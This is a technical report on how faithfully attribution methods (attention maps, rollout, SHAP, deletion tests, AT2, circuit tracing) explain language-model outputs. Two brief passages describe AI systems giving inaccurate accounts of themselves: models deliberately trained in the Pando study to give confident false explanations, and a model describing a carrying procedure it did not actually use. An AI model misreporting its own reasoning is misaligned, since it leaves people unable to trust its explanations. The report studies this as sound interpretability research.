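| Second | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Raw attention misses the first token, whose information arrived by way of the second. Rollout and flow both find it.

Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a six-layer model that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with an "unknown" token, measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared these changes with the attention scores for 2,000 sentences. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The gain was much smaller on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT trained here to classify sentiment. The last-layer correlations with gradients on 100 examples were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, so none of the three methods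 was very useful.

Both methods ignore value vectors and feed-forward networks, and both assume an equal split between attention and the residual connection. If a head's output is tiny, far more than half of the information passes through the residual connection. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "information flow" only for the propagation that rollout defines, not for the exact changes in the model's vectors. Flow is also slow on long prompts because its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so doubling the prompt can make it sixteen times slower.

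Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on models in which every position can attend to every other. They warned that in models that generate text, where a position cannot attend to later ones, both methods would favour early tokens. Suppose that in every layer the second token splits its attention equally between itself and the first. Rollout attributes 0.75 of the second token's vector to that token itself after one layer, but only 0.75²⁸, or about 0.0003, after 28 layers. Nearly all the credit goes to the first token, whatever the tokens are. Abnar and Zuidema recommended correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to before applying either method to such a model.

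### The 2019 dispute

Researchers were debating whether attention weights explain a model's predictions before transformers became dominant. Most of the models they studied were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and update a running memory. A single attention layer combined the resulting vectors into one, which a classifier used to make its prediction. Each input therefore had one set of attention weights, which researchers often printed as a heat map.

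Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights that explain predictions should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing the weights should change the predictions. On film reviews, attention had a rank correlation of about 0.3 with leave-one-out scores and 0.37 with gradients. Leave-one-out and gradients generally agreed much better with each other than attention did with leave-one-out. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processed each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65.

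Jain and Wallace tested the second expectation by shuffling the weights among the words 100 times for each input, which often barely changed the prediction. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the model's largest weight fell on "waste", in the phrase "what a waste of time". They found alternative weights that emphasised "was", and the model still gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. There were exceptions, such as when the model classified patients as diabetic, correctly or not, from their hospital records. Those predictions depended on a few informative words, and moving attention away from these words changed the predictions.

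In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) instead removed the largest weight by setting it to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. One of their recurrent models changed its decision on only about 9% of questions from Yahoo Answers and 14% of film reviews. Removing a randomly chosen weight changed about 2% of the Yahoo decisions, so attention was informative, but the top weight was seldom decisive. One likely reason is that the evidence is duplicated, as in the library example, since several sentences in a question about sport can each be enough to identify the topic.

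Serrano and Smith also removed attention weights in ranked order until the model's decision changed. Ranking the weights by their gradients often required fewer removals than ranking them by size. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking required fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In models without that mixing, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better.

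Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. A model computes its weights with parameters that it learned together with everything else, but Jain and Wallace's search set the weights directly, separately for each input, without changing those parameters, so no actual model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that some of the tasks barely needed attention. On one set of news articles, giving every word the same weight reduced the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960. Changing the weights would be expected to make little difference on a task like that.

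They then trained complete models to copy the original predictions while using different attention weights. This worked. On film reviews, the new model had an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with substantially different attention. Finally, they gave each set of weights to a simple model that processed every word in isolation, to test whether the weights helped it.

| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Film reviews |
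|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful on three tasks and practically tied for first on the fourth. They clearly contained information about which words mattered for the task. This does not show that the original model's predictions depended on those words, because the test measures how much the weights help another model.

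By this point the two sides agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about whether an explanation has to be the only one. Jain and Wallace considered a heat map misleading if a very different map went with the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention provides one possible explanation, and that finding another does not make it false. Jain and Wallace accepted that a prediction could have several plausible explanations, though they thought a model should then highlight all of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that the alternatives should worry anyone looking for one true account of the model.

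An attention map can support a claim about where a head copied information from without showing that the answer depended on that source. Suppose that in the library example one head copies the year from passage A, but would have copied it from passage B if A had been missing. Moving the weight from A to B leaves the answer unchanged. The head still took the year from A, which no deletion test could reveal, because A and B behave identically under deletion. But it would be wrong to conclude from the map that the answer depended on A, because that would require the alternatives to fail, and B would have supplied the same year.

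Most users of heat maps want to know which inputs the output depended on. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why they should use attention when other methods exist for that purpose. Neither side in the dispute had a good answer. Since then, the main answer has been that attention weights are faster to compute.

### From recurrent models to transformers

The numbers from 2019 don't carry over to current language models. Changing a classifier's only set of attention weights is a far bigger intervention than changing one of a language model's several hundred heads. Serrano and Smith warned that models with many heads might behave differently, and that a changed decision is too crude a test for a language model because almost anything can change the next word. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that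 the earlier studies mostly concerned classifiers. It argues for redistributing attention in generative models and checking whether their behaviour changes as predicted, since correlations alone are weak evidence.

Attention weights were least reliable when the network had already mixed information between words, and both 2019 studies suspected that this mixing was the cause. The suspected cause applies to transformers too, because they mix information between words in every layer.

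The ContextCite experiments on language models included an attribution method that averaged attention over all heads. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that it was nearly as accurate as deletion-based methods for some models and very inaccurate for others. Good results from an attention heat map on one model therefore don't show whether it will work on another.

### Attention sinks

In many language models, most of the attention goes to the first token, which is usually just a marker for the beginning of the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B fell on this marker for a typical prompt. Tokens like this are called attention sinks.

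One explanation is that softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when the head has nothing useful to contribute. If the weight goes to a token with a very short value vector, the head's output is close to zero, as with the weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 earlier. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the opening marker. The marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head has a large effect after an apostrophe and very little at other times.

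Barbero and colleagues argue that idle heads are useful because they keep a deep network from blending all its tokens together. When they changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the effect spread much further through Gemma 7B if they had removed the opening marker. Their theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and models trained on longer texts, and their measurements supported both predictions.

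The marker has little meaning as a word, but the model may depend on it heavily. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts how researchers first noticed sinks when they tried to save memory by discarding the oldest tokens. The model's predictions collapsed when they discarded the first few tokens, and recovered when they kept just four of them. Deleting the first token disrupts the whole model, so it is a poor test of whether that token helped to produce a particular answer.

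Researchers still do not agree on what causes attention sinks. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in that model to particular components, but concludes that there is no single mechanism because other models have sinks without one or more of those components. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) also warns that different computations can produce sinks that look the same. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that certain tasks, in which the model must act only after a trigger, require a sink. The apostrophe head in Gemma performs a naturally occurring task of this kind.

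Researchers also disagree about whether a sink is just a place for unused attention or stores information that the model retrieves later. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that many of the heads with strong sinks are largely redundant. *BOS Summary* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, cites an analysis that found global information in the sink. Heavy attention to the first token is consistent with either view, so the heat map can't show which is right.

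Engineers can remove most of the effect by changing the architecture. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate after each head, which multiplies every entry of the head's output by a number between 0 and 1:

gated output = output × sigmoid(x W)

where x is the vector at the current position and W is a learned matrix. A head can now stay silent by closing its gate. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. The models also performed better and coped better with long texts. Qiu and colleagues trained their models with gates from the start. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes a method for weakening sinks in models that already exist.

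The heat maps of a gated model look cleaner, but they may be no easier to interpret. In an ordinary model, a large weight on the first token at least suggests that a head is idle. In a gated model, a head may put most of its weight on a word that looks relevant and then close its gate, and the map shows the weight but not the gate. Some newer designs also have fewer weights to display. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* examines one that combines three layers of linear attention, which keep a running summary of fixed size, with one layer of gated softmax attention.

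People who draw heat maps for ordinary models sometimes leave out the first token and rescale the remaining weights. If the first token had 80% of the attention, this multiplies the other weights by five. That makes the map readable, but it also makes an idle head appear to attend strongly to particular words.

### Learning how much each head should count

The best case for attention is *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, in which Cohen-Wang and colleagues present a method called AT2. It gives each head a coefficient that reflects how well its weights predict the effects of removing text. The score of a source s, such as a token or a sentence, is

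score(s) = Σ θₕ × attentionₕ(s)

where the sum runs over all the heads in all the layers. For each head h, attentionₕ(s) is the total weight on the tokens of s, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and θₕ is the head's coefficient.

To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples and made 32 altered versions of each, in which each source had a 50% chance of being hidden. They recorded the probability of the original answer for each version and adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the visible sources tracked it as closely as possible. The coefficients are fitted once for the whole model and can be reused for any new answer, whereas ContextCite has to fit new scores for each answer.

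The football question from the beginning of this report shows why the heads need different coefficients. When Phi-3.5-mini lists Neil Rackers' three field goals, one head in layer 19 attends to "27", "21" and "25" in the match report, while two other heads attend to apparently unrelated words. A seemingly arbitrary token scores highest when attention is averaged over all heads, but AT2 picks out the relevant tokens.

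The researchers tested AT2 on three models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 400 examples from each of several datasets and the same two deletion tests as for ContextCite. AT2 beat average attention and gradients, and performed about as well as a separate ContextCite-style model fitted to each answer using many altered prompts. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

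The researchers also tested AT2 on questions that required two passages from a larger set. They used it to discard the less important passages and had the model answer again. The new answers were better than those based on the full set, and the improvement was greater than with average attention or with 32 altered prompts per question.

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring an answer takes less than half as long as a single run. A method of similar accuracy that alters each prompt needs at least 32 runs per answer, so AT2 uses less computation overall after about 2,000 answers. This suits a company that wants to attach attributions to every answer its own model gives, but an outside auditor of a closed model can't use AT2 because they can't see the attention weights.

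AT2's training begins with equal coefficients, which is the same as averaging the heads. All of its improvement over the average comes from the altered prompts, because the attention weights alone don't identify the heads that matter. An AT2 score is therefore a quick prediction of what a perturbation experiment would find, and its reliability depends on how accurate that prediction is. Like other methods that give each source a single score, AT2 can't show whether two passages duplicate each other or the model needs both.

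## How faithful are these methods when tested?

The good results for ContextCite, MExGen and AT2 all come from deletion tests. Researchers also test faithfulness by comparing methods with each other, intervening inside the model, or training a model to follow a rule they chose so that they know which inputs should matter.

### Deletion curves

The result of a deletion test depends on how many units the investigator deletes. To avoid picking one number, researchers often delete units one after another, starting with the highest-scored, and record the target score after each step. Comprehensiveness is then the average drop over all the steps:

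comprehensiveness = (1/n) Σ [ f(x) − f(x without the k highest-scored units) ]

where f is the target score, n is the number of units and k runs from 1 to n. A high value is good. Sufficiency is the average drop when only the k highest-scored units remain, with k running from 0 to n − 1, so a low value is good. Some studies use only a few points on the curve. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* averages sufficiency over inputs that keep between 5% and 50% of their tokens.

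Suppose a method ranks the library passages in the order A, B, C. Deleting A changes nothing, deleting A and B lowers the probability by 0.8, and deleting all three also lowers it by 0.8. Comprehensiveness is (0 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.53, and no other ranking does better. The results change if the model needs both passages:

| Comprehensiveness | Either A or B is enough | Both A and B are needed |
|---|---|---|
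| Best ranking (A, B, C) | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Worst ranking (C, A, B) | 0.27 | 0.53 |

A score of 0.53 is the best possible in one case and the worst possible in the other, so a reader can't tell whether it is good without knowing these limits.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, showed that real classifiers have the same problem. They tried every possible deletion order on short Yelp reviews to find the highest and lowest scores any ranking could get. The upper limit was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second.

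The limits also depend on how many words a model relies on. Edin and colleagues give the example of two models that each take a weighted sum of four features. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. These weights are the correct attributions, but their comprehensiveness is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, which relies on fewer features.

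They propose rescaling each score between its limits:

normalised score = (score − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

In the library example, the best ranking now scores 1 and the worst scores 0, whether the passages are substitutes or complements. Trying every order is impossible for long texts, so Edin and colleagues also developed an approximate search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step. When it keeps five orders, the search needs about 50,000 model runs for a 100-word text. That took about a minute with BERT, but it would require a lot of computation with a large language model.

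Edin and colleagues applied this normalisation to twelve classifiers, five datasets and eight attribution methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and attention weights. It often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations. It hardly changed how the methods ranked within one model, where the rank correlation between the old and new scores was at least 0.81 on every dataset. They also found eleven studies in leading conferences and journals that had compared unnormalised scores between models, so the conclusions of those studies may be wrong. Comparisons of several methods on a single model, like those in the ContextCite and MExGen experiments, are probably safe from this problem, although Edin and colleagues did not test models that write answers.

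### Tests that resemble the method

A method that ranks units by deleting them has an advantage in a test that also deletes them, even when the test's score is normalised. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, proved this for two common tests. One deletes the highest-scored word and checks whether the classifier changes its decision. The other deletes each word separately and calculates the rank correlation between the resulting drops in the classifier's confidence and the attribution scores. No method can beat leave-one-out on either test, because its scores are those same drops.

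If a deletion test really measures the quality of an explanation, there seems to be no reason to use LIME or SHAP at all. One could simply search for the ranking that does best on the test. Zhou and Shah did this for a RoBERTa model that classified the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, using the difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency as the target:

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
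|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

Zhou and Shah checked whether the search merely exploits the test. The rankings it found also did well, on average, on other deletion tests and on tests where the researchers knew which words mattered. Zhou and Shah concluded that people should use the search more widely. Their results suggest that a high deletion score carries information about the model, even when a method was designed to get one.

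The table shows that LIME's ranking was better at predicting one series of deletions, but this doesn't mean LIME is closer than SHAP to how the model works. Zhou and Shah point out that a test can be built to favour any method, for example by measuring how close every other method's scores are to its own. They recommend judging explanations by whether they help with a practical task.

The choice of baseline can also bias the comparison. Edin and colleagues tested eight methods by replacing words with mask tokens, and five of those methods also used a mask token to represent a missing word. Attention weights involve no replacement, so they lacked this advantage. In the *ICE* results for Llama 3.2, attention's win rate fell by half when the test used infilling instead of deletion, which shows how much this choice can matter. Investigators can reduce the circularity by scoring an attribution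 with a different kind of change from the one that produced it.

### Removing words gradually

Deleting whole words can produce text unlike the model's training data. Some researchers therefore use softer tests, which randomly set the embeddings of some words to zero. A word's attribution score is its chance of being kept, so a word with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance. If the output stays close to the original, the attribution is rated high on sufficiency.

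Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a serious flaw in this test. A method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text, which preserves the output even if the method ranks the words badly. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and got a sufficiency score of 0.132 (higher is better here), while Integrated Gradients kept 18 words and got 0.089. Random scores beat all six established methods in that comparison, including attention.

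Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score to a power, chosen for each method so that all methods keep the same expected share of the words. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95%, using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three classification datasets and two that require longer answers.

Raw attention from the last layer beat random scores on sufficiency for both models (0.493 to 0.427 and 0.461 to 0.365). On comprehensiveness it was no better than random (0.768 against 0.779 and 0.507 against 0.499). No method led consistently on sufficiency. Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average comprehensiveness. They did not test SHAP or LIME.

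The methods generally beat random scores only when the share was above one half. That is a weak result for attributions, since people usually look at the few most highly shaded words. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the methods had put the top words in the wrong order or the models needed more context to do the task.

### Training a model to handle missing words

A more radical solution is to train the model so that removing a word is no longer strange. Guide Labs, the company behind *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argues that an attribution is faithful only if it meets two conditions. The first is agreement, which means that the scores predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model:

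| observed change − predicted change | ≤ ξ

where ξ is the largest error the investigator will accept. Anyone who calculates the predicted change must use only the attribution scores, without running the altered input. The other condition is validity. The interventions must be of a kind that the model learned to handle in training, because otherwise the observed change may show only how the model reacts to unfamiliar input.

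By this standard, SHAP and leave-one-out, as usually applied to language models, fail on validity. Gradients do not meet the agreement criterion because they measure the effect of tiny changes, while people want to know the effect of large ones.

Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, to meet both conditions. During training, it learns to restore randomly chosen tokens that have been replaced with a mask token. The proportion of masked tokens varies from almost none to all. The model therefore learns to treat the mask token as "no information at this position", so it has a meaningful way to represent a missing token, which ordinary autoregressive models lack.

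Guide Labs uses Integrated Gradients to attribute an output to its input tokens, with the mask token's embedding as the baseline. Each token in the training data was either masked or present, so the model saw the two ends of the path from the baseline to the token's actual embedding, but never the mixtures in between. The paper wrongly describes the whole path as running through states that the model saw in training. Replacing a token with the mask and rerunning the model would avoid this problem.

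Guide Labs is promoting its own design, and its evidence for input attribution is weak. The paper's four measures of interpretability all concern the concepts that the model represents internally. None tests whether the input scores predict the effect of masking a token, which is what the agreement condition requires.

The validity condition is still useful for judging other methods because it identifies what is missing when an investigator deletes half a prompt and treats the result as the model's behaviour without that information. But it is too strict to require of every experiment, because an investigator may want to know how the model responds to unusual prompts. A trained absent state also does not solve every problem with removal. Masking the sentence about Charlie in the earlier example would still change who "He" refers to.

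The approach also requires control over training. Guide Labs credits earlier researchers with achieving something similar by fine-tuning an existing model on masked text, but an outside auditor could not use either method on a closed model.

### When methods disagree

People have no test they can fully trust, so they often run several methods and check whether the results match. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used tools such as LIME and SHAP at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

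The data scientists rarely cared about the exact scores, which 24 of them considered impossible to compare between methods. They looked at the top features, their order, and whether each had a positive or negative effect. One described a loan refusal in which one method counted a bankruptcy in favour of the refusal and another counted it against.

To measure this, Krishna and colleagues defined several kinds of agreement. The simplest is the share of top features that two explanations have in common:

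feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

If two methods each list five sentences and three appear on both lists, their feature agreement is 0.6. Stricter versions of this measure also require the features to have the same rank or the same sign.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets and found that they frequently disagreed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises these results and reports median rank correlations below 0.5 for methods that people widely treat as interchangeable. The researchers also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

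Those were mostly classifiers for tables, images and short texts. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) found a similar problem with language models that explain their own answers. It used LIME and a form of Integrated Gradients to judge which of several written explanations best matched the inputs the model had relied on. Over 10,880 examples of commonsense questions, the two methods chose the same best explanation only about 20% of the time. Training models to write explanations that matched one method's scores mostly did not make the explanations more consistent with the other method.

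Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, as leave-one-out and Shapley values did in the library example. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods use the same payoff for each group of features, the same baseline, the same kinds of altered input and, if they use gradients, the same path. When two heat maps conflict, an investigator should first check that both explain the same target score for the same units, then compare how each method treats missing text. If all of these match and the attribution scores still differ, the likely causes are sampling error or a poor approximation, and more runs may resolve the difference.

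### Agreement can mislead too

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, provide evidence that several methods can agree and still be wrong. They applied SHAP to features inside a language model, where they could change each feature directly and measure the effect.

The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item is a feature that ideally responds to something recognisable, such as praise. Xie and Al-Moubayed used a dictionary of 32,768 features for the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. They then trained two simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the features whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. One was linear and the other was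 a small neural network. They used SHAP to divide the credit for each probe's prediction among the features.

The researchers used steering to test what the features did in GPT-2 itself. They added a fixed amount to one feature, converted the result back into an internal vector and let the model continue from there. They then measured how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. Because the autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect, the baseline was a run that passed through the autoencoder without any edit.

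They compared the SHAP scores, averaged over 2,000 sentences, with the steering effects of 116 features:

| Rank correlation of SHAP scores with | Linear probe | Neural-network probe |
|---|---|---|
| The size of the effect | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| The direction of the effect | −0.05 | −0.16 |

The correlations with size were modest but statistically significant, while those with direction were not significant. In the neural-network probe, SHAP and two gradient-based methods had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other, and agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the measured effects. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test on random sets of 20 features, none of the results, including the correlations with size, remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

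There are two reasons not to judge SHAP by the table. First, SHAP explained the probes, whereas the steering changed GPT-2, and a probe can rely on a feature that GPT-2 ignores when it chooses the next word. Second, the Shapley values for the linear probe were exact, so sampling error can't explain the gap between the scores and the effects.

The averaging also makes the result for direction almost inevitable in the linear case, where a feature's SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its activation in the sentence and its average activation in 100 background sentences. The researchers averaged this score over 2,000 other sentences from the same dataset. The average activations in the two samples should be nearly equal, so the averaged score is close to zero and its sign depends largely on which sentences were in each sample. The probe's raw weights, which don't have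 this problem, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effect.

Scores for individual sentences are a fairer test. For this test, the researchers switched features off instead of steering them. Among features active in a sentence, SHAP's correlation with the direction of the effect was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network. These correlations are weak, but better than those for the averaged scores, which were negative on the same test.

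Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested SHAP on two sets of 100 sentence pairs in which the change in sentiment was known. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP was fairly good at identifying the features whose activity had changed, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they removed a sentence's only emotional word, it scored just 0.52. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, each too weak to detect. A method that is good at detecting the influence of something in the text may therefore be poor at detecting the influence of its absence.

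### Models with a planted rule

In most tests, nobody knows which inputs the model used. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, avoided this problem by training models to follow rules they had chosen. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, to answer yes or no to questions such as whether to buy a car. Each question described ten fields, such as brand, colour and price. The correct answer depended on a decision tree that used one to four of these fields, and the researchers kept only models that followed their tree on more than 95% of new examples.

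They also trained a third of the models to explain their answers truthfully by naming the fields that mattered, and another third to give confident but false explanations that mentioned only irrelevant fields. The rest had no training in explaining their answers.

A separate language model, GPT-5.1, then had to work out each rule from ten questions and answers. GPT-4.1 used GPT-5.1's guess to predict how the model being explained would answer 90 more questions. In some versions of the test, GPT-5.1 also received that model's own explanations or the output of one interpretability tool.

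Two of the tools were gradient attribution and relevance patching (RelP). Both are gradient methods and require access to the model's weights. Gradient attribution measures how quickly the output would change if a token's embedding changed very slightly. After the model computes its answer, a single backward pass through the network finds this rate of change for every token. *Pando* used the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" as the output, and added up the lengths of the token gradients in each field. RelP uses a modified backward pass.

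| Given to GPT-5.1 besides the ten examples | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

The percentages show how often the predictions were correct. When the models gave false explanations of themselves or had not learned to give any, the gradient methods improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 percentage points over the ten examples alone. When the models' explanations were true, asking for them led to more accurate predictions than using any tool. The margins of error are about 2 points either way, so the advantage of plain gradients is small, although it appeared in all three conditions.

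Prediction was hard because GPT-5.1 had to find the exact thresholds as well as the right fields. The gain was larger for naming the correct fields alone, where RelP raised the F1 score from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100 for models with no trained explanation. Zhong and colleagues also analysed what the scores depended on in the car-buying models. Whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in RelP scores, 19% for plain gradients, and about 2% or less for the other tools they analysed, which read the model's internal representations. The scores from those other tools depended mostly on which field was being scored, whether or not the model used it.

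*Pando* did not test SHAP or LIME, so its results don't show whether either would have helped. Only an automated research agent tried attention weights, which it discarded while looking for a better tool, and this was not a controlled comparison. Perturbation methods would also be hard to include fairly, because LIME and SHAP run the model on altered inputs and each run provides another question and answer in a test that allowed only ten. Anyone with extra runs could change one field at a time and learn much of the rule directly.

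A planted rule gives researchers an answer to check against, but it makes the test less realistic. The fields had clear labels, the rules were short and the model was tiny by current standards. In a real prompt, the relevant information may be spread over several sentences or only implied. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools which fail under these favourable conditions are unlikely to succeed in harder ones. The gains from gradients are weaker evidence about real prompts, because success on an easy problem may not carry over.

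### Do attributions help people?

The predictors in *Pando* were language models, and people may use the same information differently. Much of the evidence about people is discouraging. Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists did not properly understand their interpretability tools and could not use them effectively to find faults in models. They also cite Lakkaraju and Bastani, who studied whether misleading explanations could persuade experts to deploy a racially biased model, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that a supposedly interpretable model could make people worse at noticing and correcting its mistakes.

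The risk is greatest when an explanation is convincing and the model is wrong. Edin and colleagues cite an experiment by Kayser and colleagues (2024) in which incorrect explanations persuaded doctors to accept an incorrect diagnosis. Jacovi and Goldberg described a similar danger with their example of the judge.

Token patterns, combinations of words that distinguish one group of language model outputs from another, can help people with a narrower task. In *What's the Difference?* (2025), participants tried to identify systematic differences between two groups of outputs, such as those caused by a change of prompt, both with and without these patterns. The patterns significantly increased the number of real differences that people found, but only slightly reduced the number of false ones. Some participants missed the main difference even with the patterns. Participants may have reported false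 differences because they had not been told that the patterns covered every significant difference.

This success doesn't show that a heat map would help, because token patterns describe many outputs, whereas an attribution explains one. To test whether a heat map helps, researchers could show people a prompt and an answer, then ask them to predict how the answer would change if a particular sentence were missing. One group would see the real attribution, another would see an equally neat heat map with the scores shuffled, and a third would see none. The shuffled map is needed because highlighting alone may make people feel more confident or read more carefully. Only an advantage over the shuffled map would show that people had learned something about the model from the scores.

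## Does knowing which inputs mattered show how the model reasoned?

Even if a heat map passed that test and people learned from it which parts of a prompt an answer depended on, they would still not know what the model had done with those parts. Arithmetic is the clearest example.

### Three ways to add 36 and 59

A model that answers "95" to "36 + 59" might have memorised the sum. It might have added the digits from right to left and carried the one. Or it might have estimated the total, worked out the last digit separately and combined the two. If the probability of "95" is close to 1 when both numbers are in the prompt and close to 0 when either is missing, each number has a Shapley value of about 0.5 and a leave-one-out score of about 1, whichever procedure the model used.

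The perturbation and Shapley scores are correct, but they would be the same for any procedure that produced the same outputs, because both methods use only the model's outputs for altered inputs. Attention weights come from inside the model, so they could differ between procedures. However, a weight shows only that information moved between two positions, and attention maps leave out the feed-forward steps, which may do much of the arithmetic.

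By testing a model on many sums and looking at its mistakes, an investigator can learn something about its procedure that a single correct answer would not show. A model that forgets to carry would answer 85, and a model that memorised its sums would fail on pairs it had never seen.

A procedural account has to describe the steps between input and output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) looks for features, which are interpretable building blocks of a model's computation, and circuits, the processes by which features interact to produce an output. Anthropic's researchers used this approach to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model added "something near 36" to "something near 60" to get about 92. Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the only number within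 five of 92 that ends in 5.

This account includes intermediate results that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Unlike a score of 0.5 for each number, it also lets us predict what would happen if part of the process failed. If someone switched off the last-digit path, the answer should stay close to 95 but often end in the wrong digit.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the researchers also asked the model how it had found the answer. The model described adding digit by digit and carrying, and did not mention the shortcuts.

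Circuits can be incomplete too. In another example, about whether the model recognised a person's name, Anthropic's researchers had to change features by far more than their normal activity to get interesting effects. They took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### Knowledge that is not in the prompt

Attribution over a prompt can credit only units of the prompt, but much of what a model uses is stored in its weights, including facts and rules such as 6 and 9 adding up to a number ending in 5. If someone asks for the capital of Uganda without supplying any documents, deleting "Uganda" makes "Kampala" very unlikely, so "Uganda" gets a high score. The word did matter, but the model learned the link between the country and its capital in training, and no unit in the prompt stands for that link.

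Some of this knowledge affects the constant, which is the target score with all the units removed. In the library example, the model gives the correct year with probability 0.1 even when all three passages are missing, and the Shapley values divide only the remaining 0.8. If the model had learned the year in training and gave it with probability 0.9 whatever the prompt contained, the constant would be 0.9 and every passage would score zero. Heat maps usually leave out the constant, and a program that rescales the scores to use its full range of colours can make random noise around zero look like strong influence. Anyone publishing an attribution should therefore also report the constant, which takes one extra run to measure.

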